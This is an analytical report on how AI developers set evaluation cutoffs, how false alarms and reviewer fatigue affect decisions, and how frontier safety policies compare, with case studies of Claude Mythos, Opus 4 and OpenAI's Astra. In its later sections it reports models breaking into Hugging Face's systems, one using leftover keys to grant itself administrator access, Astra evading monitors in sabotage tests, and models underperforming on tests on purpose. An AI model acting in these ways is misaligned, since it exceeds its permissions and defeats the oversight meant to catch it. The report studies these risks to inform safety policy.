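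Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out what forecasters should do if compliance depends on the warning threshold. They extended the usual comparison of costs with a compliance rate that falls as false alarms increase. In their model, forecasters can do better by accounting for this drop in compliance when they choose a threshold.

The same method works for AI evaluations. In the worked case, 10% of models are hazardous, d′ is 1.5 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose managers, like Bliss and colleagues' participants, act on the same share of alarms as are true. At a cutoff of 0.22, the test raises an alarm for 90% of hazardous models, but only 19% of its alarms are true, so managers act on 19% of them and stop only about 18% of hazardous models. At a stricter cutoff of 1.3, the test raises an alarm for 58% of hazardous models, and 40%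 of its alarms are true. Managers then stop 0.58 × 0.40 = 23% of hazardous models, more than at the lower cutoff, even though the test raises fewer alarms.

But this only slightly improves a very poor result. If a rule forced managers to act on every alarm at 0.22, they would stop 90%.

| How managers respond | Cutoff | Hazardous models stopped | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They act on every alarm | 0.22 | 90% | 0.57F |
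| They show mild fatigue | 0.30 | 74% | 0.80F |
| They match probabilities | 0.22 | 18% | 1.72F |
| They match probabilities | 1.30 | 23% | 1.57F |

Halting every model without testing it would cause a loss of 0.9F, where F is again the loss from a false alarm. If managers match probabilities, both cutoffs cause a larger loss than that.

In the row for mild fatigue, managers ignore one alarm in five if all alarms are false, none if all are true, and a proportionate share in between. The best cutoff then rises only from 0.22 to about 0.30. If managers ignored a fixed share of alarms regardless of how many were false, the best cutoff wouldn't change, because raising it wouldn't make them more attentive. A company that wants to raise its cutoff because of fatigue therefore needs evidence that its managers would respond better to fewer alarms, not just that they ignore some.

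A better test helps much more than a stricter cutoff. With a d′ of 3 and a cutoff of about 2.1, even managers who matched probabilities would stop 68% of hazardous models.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

A developer that tested ten models a year at the 0.22 cutoff would halt between four and five of them, nearly four needlessly. A nurse may hear that many false alarms in an hour. People are unlikely to start ignoring an alarm that comes every few months and that a committee then spends days discussing.

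The tornado studies are a closer comparison. The counties Lim and colleagues studied had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and their residents never learned how unreliable the warnings were. Managers at AI companies would find it even harder to learn how often their alarms are false, because a company that halts a model usually can't find out what the model would have done, whereas residents soon find out whether a tornado came. Managers are therefore unlikely to match their response to the true share of false alarms.

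That is only partly reassuring, because a halt can cost a company a lot of money and disappoint everyone who worked on the launch, and people who wanted the launch can assume the alarm was false. A few expensive halts with weak explanations might damage trust more than hundreds of beeps. None of these experiments measured that. The students in the road-salting experiment, for instance, stood to lose only a small cash prize.

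Hospital research is more relevant to the automated flags that developers use to monitor deployed models. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are seriously harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest (invented figures). Reviewers would get about 1,010 flags a day, but only nine or ten would be correct. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would keep ten or eleven people busy full-time. They could dismiss every flag and be wrong less than 1% of the time, so they would probably become less alert.

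Fatigue among these reviewers could also prevent a halt that managers would have supported. If a tired reviewer closes the only flag that shows a model disabling its own monitoring, the committee won't learn about it. Companies can measure this risk by secretly adding known cases of misbehaviour to the queue and counting how many reviewers catch. They can reduce it by fitting alarm settings to each case and not repeating alarms for conditions that staff already know about, as Drew and colleagues recommend for hospitals. They can also grade their responses, so that weaker findings lead to something milder than a halt.

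LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests giving managers the estimated probability of hazard along with any recommendation to halt. A manager who hears "there is a 10% chance of severe harm, and we halt at 5%" knows that the model is probably safe, and so may be less likely to feel misled when the problem turns out to be minor than one who hears only "the model failed". LeClerc also cites research on warning systems for drivers in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. When a developer lifts a halt, it should therefore tell its staff what set off the alarm and what the investigation found.

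### GPT-2

Developers also need the public and governments to believe their warnings. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It declined to release the full version because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping researchers from checking its claims. Defenders thought that holding the model back was a useful rehearsal for when a model really was dangerous.

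By August, two recent computer science graduates had built and published their own copy of GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 plainly posed no danger of severe harm, so by that standard the delay was a false alarm. But OpenAI had warned of misuse rather than catastrophe, and the delay did little harm.

Governments did not dismiss the next big warning, which suggests that one false alarm is not enough to destroy trust. This evidence is limited, because the warning came seven years later and from a different company.

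### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and the White House considered new rules for releasing models.

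A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some cybersecurity specialists thought the reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) added that, in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good at finding bugs and writing *exploits* (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw). The critics also pointed out that no disaster had followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5.

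Others defended the warning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier leading models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose own explainer had drawn complaints of alarmism, was less certain and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

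The most careful public review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model could write exploits. Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference between the two models because they had results from an early version of Mythos, or from benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

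Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also spending far more on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws lies partly in raising fewer false alarms, which leaves people fewer bad reports to check.

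The review supports part of Anthropic's warning and weakens another part. It doesn't settle whether an unrestricted release would have caused severe harm, but Epoch AI expected successful attacks to rise sharply if such abilities became widely available and people didn't fix flaws much faster.

### False alarms and successful precautions

The absence of a disaster by May is weak evidence against Anthropic's warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in April saw a 50% chance that an open release would be hazardous. If it would be, they expected an 80% chance of visible severe harm within a month of an open release, but only a 5% chance within a month of a restricted one. A month without such harm should lower their 50% estimate to 17% if the release was open, but only to 49% if it was restricted.

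GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is better evidence because many more people could use it. But it was weaker than Mythos by Epoch AI's measure, and defenders had already begun fixing the flaws Mythos had found.

A warning that leads people to prevent the harm is a hit, but it looks like a false alarm because the harm never occurs. Telling the two apart requires other evidence. With Mythos, investigators can check whether the reported flaws were real, whether attackers could have used them and whether anyone would have repaired them without the warning. With GPT-2, people could see what happened after OpenAI eventually released the full model.

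Precautions may also work for only a limited time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in downloadable models had made the dispute irrelevant. He reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer thought such abilities could be kept from malicious people. If the agencies are right, the benefit of restricting Mythos was a head start for defenders, which was worth having if they used it to fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited.

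A warning can also be justified when there turns out to be no danger. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers call him an alarmist when none appears. If his estimate is right, no wolf will appear after 19 out of 20 of his warnings, and the villagers would have to hear 59 warnings in a row without a wolf before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. A developer that announced five halts a year, each for a 5% risk, would take about twelve years to reach 59, even if everyone could find out afterwards whether each model had been safe.

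## How do companies' safety policies write the cutoff down?

In their frontier safety policies, AI companies mostly promise that if a model has ability X, they will not train or release it until safeguard Y is in place. They almost never publish a cutoff such as "halt at a 5% chance of severe harm."

METR and others worked out this if-then form in 2023. One of the people involved explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they hoped a company that promised not to go past X without Y would hurry to build Y. Such a policy can therefore work well without ever causing a halt, as long as the company believes the rule would stop it.

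Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed in December. More companies promised policies around the 2024 Seoul summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had kept that promise by the end of 2025 and six had not.

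To turn the if-then form into a usable rule, a company has to decide what triggers it, what evidence counts, what must stop and who signs off.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy sorted models and their protections into *AI Safety Levels*, each with a list of required controls. It also required the company to run specified evaluations every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer of computing scale between the models it tested and the danger level.

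These rules proved hard to follow exactly. Anthropic's version history (2026) includes an October 2024 list of shortfalls. One round of evaluations finished three days late. The company had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it thought were better, arguably without making the policy update this required. In one domain, its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models noticeably less safe.

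Version 2.0, published the same month, required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Version 2.0 also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how much further scaling would add to a model's capabilities. The change to testing is easy to defend, but dropping the fixed buffer is harder to defend because being unable to measure the distance to a danger is a reason to keep a wide margin.

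Anthropic downgraded one threshold at the same time. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level the policy described, did not call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation.

Despite these changes, version 2.2, of May 2025, kept Anthropic's central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, that commitment was no longer unconditional. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

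In the latest version, 3.4 of July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. It lists four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the few world-class specialists needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and skill to sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
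- automating research in fields such as AI itself.

For each, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. It promises to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it won't promise to meet the whole recommended standard alone. It also says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

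The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

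Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. The July wording makes clear that the threshold is crossed only if progress accelerates. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend could just continue, and it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That may be the right danger to look for, but under this wording AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the rule has any effect.

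Version 3.4 no longer includes the lower threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached. Anthropic concedes that an earlier or more measurable threshold might be sensible. It has partly made up for the loss by treating sabotage as a danger regardless of whether a model could do a junior researcher's job.

Anthropic now puts the main evidence in a *Risk Report*, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. A new release doesn't need its own report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The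 chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report and any resulting plans. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board, must also approve.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the research threshold:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
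- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and one is careless. In that case, no finding obliges Anthropic to stop, though it says it would also strongly consider pausing in cases where it isn't obliged to.

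The cutoff formula partly supports this approach, since a rival's equally dangerous model is a reason for a higher cutoff. But the cutoff should rise gradually with the share of the harm the rival would cause anyway, whereas Anthropic's commitment stops applying as soon as the conditions about rivals aren't met.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it won't keep. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

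### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the if-then form. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
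| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

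If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans a release.

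OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the ability being tested. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, which inform its decision but don't determine it. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, clear it if the scores are low enough, or ask for more evidence from a *deep dive*, such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

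A second test reduces false alarms but can add misses. As an invented example, suppose the automated tests flag 80% of models with a dangerous ability and 30% of models without it, and a deep dive then confirms 90% of the flagged models that have the ability and 20% of the flagged models that don't. If only flagged models get a deep dive, the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 6%, but the hit rate also falls, from 80% to 72%. The indicative thresholds should therefore be low enough that the first step rarely misses a dangerous model. OpenAI's framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so outsiders can't judge whether they are low enough.

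OpenAI's written policy covers one cause of missed findings, which is a model deliberately underperforming on tests. When this happens, staff must either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper estimate of it.

The advisory group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls this version clearly better than the first but says the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance OpenAI needs. Without that, the post argues, the framework isn't much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, because a precise capability threshold does little good if any safeguard might count as sufficient.

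The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits doing so, and it remains more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This overstates the change, because the earlier rule applied to the risk left after safeguards and so did not forbid releasing a capable model with good protections.

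In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August 2026, it told reporters that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical under the existing framework and described the safeguards it would require. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said a framework for this was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, explains the company's current protections from training to release. No new Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

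OpenAI also has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with regulation. This framework has its own risk tiers, including one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. A finding that a model is manipulative could therefore matter under one framework but not the other.

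### Google DeepMind and Meta

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes *Critical Capability Levels* at which a model without extra protection could cause severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests with "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the level itself. If a model reaches a level, an internal governance body must accept a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. For advanced AI research abilities, this requirement also applies to large-scale internal use.

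An alert threshold is a sensible way to handle uncertain tests because it sets the cutoff below the dangerous level. But the company gives itself a lot of discretion elsewhere, and Stelling and colleagues criticize its heavy use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also found that it was the only company to cover all four risk areas they looked for, including harmful manipulation.

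Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the ways a model could help cause them. A model is *High* risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. It is *Critical* if continuing to develop it could contribute that much, or if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk under the planned release. Meta must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deploying either kind. It can continue developing a Critical model only if it keeps catastrophic risk within "acceptable levels".

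Meta chooses its evaluations according to a model's abilities and the latest research, rather than using a fixed set. It assesses models before and after adding safeguards. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a release.

Some of Meta's descriptions are fairly concrete. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software at much lower cost than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them. Meta has also made another cyber scenario easier to trigger. The earlier version, which Stelling and colleagues quote, involved breaking into a company network with the best available protection. The new version involves a company network with only typical protection, which a weaker model could defeat.

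Meta promises tighter security controls to prevent theft of the weights of High models, but for Critical models, which are more dangerous, it promises these controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### xAI's numbers

xAI, the developer of Grok, wrote two of its rules as test scores. Under its August 2025 framework, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state to be true.

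Anyone with the same questions could check these limits, but their justification is unclear. The first could be justified by starting from the harm society is willing to accept. The earlier calculation for cybercrime did this, and it implied that safeguards should cut criminals' effective access to between 0.74% and 7.4% of what a public release would give them. One in 20, or 5%, falls within that range, but an answer rate differs from effective access because people can ask again. If each rephrased request has an independent 4.9% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. After 60 tries, the chance is 95%. The limit might still be adequate if xAI bans users after a few attempts, so it has to be judged together with the monitoring.

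The limit also needs a sample size. On a test of 100 queries, a model with a true answer rate of 4% would fail 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would pass 9% of the time.

The honesty limit is more puzzling because it would allow a model that lied in 49% of the test's situations. MASK is designed to tempt models into lying, so such a model might lie much less in ordinary use. But nothing suggests that danger begins at 50%. A model that rarely lied could still be hazardous if its lies hid its own sabotage. To justify this cutoff, xAI would have to show that hazardous models exceed it much more often than safe ones do. Stelling and colleagues found that no company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders can't derive either limit from the expected harm.

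xAI had earlier proposed more thresholds of this kind. Its draft framework included specific scores for dangerous capabilities, which it removed from the final version. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. People outside the company could notice this only because the draft had contained numbers.

### The policies compared

| Policy | What trips it | What evidence counts | What must stop | Who signs off |
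|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds described in words, with a partly numerical one for automated research | Risk Reports that draw on tests and other evidence; no tests fixed in advance | Development and deployment of models past the research threshold, but only under certain conditions about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust |
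| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in three areas | Automated tests with unpublished score thresholds, deep dives and overall judgment | High: mainly release without safeguards. Critical: further development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds, then a safety case | General release, and some large-scale internal use, until the safety case is accepted | An internal governance body |
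| Meta, version 2 | A substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Tests chosen for each model, before and after safeguards | Release until risk is moderate or lower; for Critical models, development unless risk is acceptable | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | Answering 1 in 20 restricted queries, or lying half the time on MASK | The scores themselves | Deployment | No dedicated executive risk officer |

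### An assessment of twelve policies

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

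Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Any company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion.

A company that adopted all the best existing commitments would still have scored only 39% on risk analysis, the area closest to the cutoff and the one where those commitments were weakest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Hardly any had a process for finding kinds of danger they hadn't already listed, and the companies' measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. It was often unclear who could veto a launch. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

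The low scores are based on criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power. The researchers call it an aspirational standard for such a young industry. Three of the researchers, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, also helped write that framework, and SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the policy that came third. Other rankings differ, and AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5%, partly because it also counted what companies do outside their written policies.

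The assessment also measured whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could get a high score for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% no longer applies to its current policy. Version 3 would probably gain points for its reports and lose some for weakening the commitment to pause.

### Vague wording or exact scores?

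Vague wording lets experts use evidence that nobody anticipated. It also helps avoid a problem seen in Anthropic's early experience, where a rule that treats a three-day delay as a violation distracts people from more serious problems. Tests also become outdated quickly, so a company that committed to a score in 2023 might now be halting every model or learning nothing from the test.

Vague wording leads to worse decisions even if everyone is honest. Suppose the managers in the worked case read "significantly help" differently from one launch to the next, so that the cutoff varies around its best value of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 1. The hit rate falls from 90% to 82%, the false-alarm rate rises from 41% to 44%, and the expected loss per model rises from 0.57F to 0.76F, where F is the loss from a false alarm.

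Managers' readings are unlikely to vary at random when the company wants to launch. If managers always interpreted the words in a way that raised the cutoff by one standard deviation, they would catch only 61% of hazardous models. The loss would be 0.88F, about the same as from halting every model without testing.

Exact scores prevent this kind of drift, but a company can manipulate the test instead. Suppose a model answers 1% of plainly worded restricted requests and 30% of cleverly disguised ones. If a tenth of the test requests are disguised, the model answers 3.9% overall and stays under xAI's limit. If half are disguised, it answers 15.5% and exceeds the limit. A company could also train the model to refuse the requests in the test. The strictness of a published limit therefore depends on the test questions. xAI scored 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind,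 which suggests that numerical limits alone don't make a good policy.

The law may be encouraging companies to write vague policies. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could easily show that a model answered 6% of restricted queries when the limit was 5%, but would have much more trouble proving that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Companies that write precise rules therefore take on more legal risk.

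A policy can avoid much of this trade-off by stating the harm to prevent and its highest acceptable probability, and keeping both fixed for years. Only the test score that corresponds to that probability has to change with the test and the base rate. Before testing each model, a company could publish that score, the sample size and a description of the questions, while keeping the questions themselves secret. It could then choose a better test next time, but it couldn't move the cutoff after seeing the result. OpenAI already chooses its indicative thresholds in advance, so it would only need to publish them.

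## What has happened when a threshold was reached or a hazard was missed?

### Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic had released every model under the second of its AI Safety Levels, the baseline protections in its policy at the time. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, without knowing whether the model needed the added protections.

The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4 helped people with the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, gave it long virology tasks, had experts probe it, and checked whether it could get DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of these tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule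 out that it had crossed the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said the model was too close to the threshold to rule out the risk, though the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy required the higher level of protection for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below it. Anthropic nevertheless called its decision proactive and pointed out that the policy let it use more protection than it was sure it needed. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic thought the policy required the decision.

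Anthropic went ahead with the launch but added protections. *Classifiers*, separate AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs, blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. They were meant to stop people from extracting long chains of instructions, not single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. To illustrate with invented figures, copying a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours.

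The protections required some extra computing, and the classifiers wrongly blocked some legitimate questions. These drawbacks are small enough to justify a very low cutoff. If they are a thousandth as large as the harm the protections would prevent from a hazardous model, a developer should apply the protections whenever the probability of hazard is above about 0.1%. Hardly any evaluation can show that a risk is below that, so "we can't rule it out" was about the right trigger. It would be a poor trigger for cancelling a model, which has far larger drawbacks.

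Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its Frontier Red Team later continued to describe the decision as precautionary. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer suggests that an unprotected Opus 4 might have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, but the trial was too small to settle the question. The protections may or may not have been needed, but adding them before it was sure gave Anthropic practice, which had some value either way. Anthropic had similar trouble ruling out an ability in Opus 4.6, but the ability was automated research rather than weapons.

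### OpenAI's Astra

In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, was much better at programming and hacking than earlier models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop further development after a Critical finding until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet made that finding about Astra, and it stopped only part of the work. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra tasks were still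 on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work moved first.

OpenAI used the time to find out whether Astra was Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test could therefore no longer measure improvement, and because the flaws were public, Astra's training data might have included them. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra was much more successful on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

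Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they can be enough to show a large difference. If Sol had succeeded on 6 and Astra on 16 (invented figures), two equally able models would produce a gap that wide by chance less than 1% of the time. Testing on newer flaws also addressed the concern about contamination, which adding questions from the old benchmark could not have done.

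The threshold refers to real, well-defended systems, so OpenAI also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that started when someone opened a web page, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, so the company had to judge how far success on a few would carry over to others.

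OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol, before any other safeguard applied. OpenAI also tested the models with *honeypots*, tempting targets that a model has no permission to attack. With the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

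OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company added automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later.

The halt and the safeguards had drawbacks. Security work delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it was checking. After the launch, the safeguards could interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. Axios reported that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses.

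The safety results OpenAI published at launch showed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to. It broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, so these findings don't show that it was more dangerous. But they do show that monitoring, one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release, had become weaker in one respect.

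### Which pauses were due to Astra?

OpenAI had already stopped some work in July because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Several of the pauses overlapped and are easy to confuse.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Gradually, after a check of each task |
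| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Hugging Face incident; OpenAI's August account also cited early results from Astra | After two weeks |
| Large reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra | Both, according to the August account | The main run restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The finding of 7 August | As each task met the requirements |

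Only the last row clearly describes a response to an evaluation finding about Astra alone. OpenAI said that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another model from the same family misbehaved in a separate test on 19 July. The model found secret key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

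### Did the Astra halt work?

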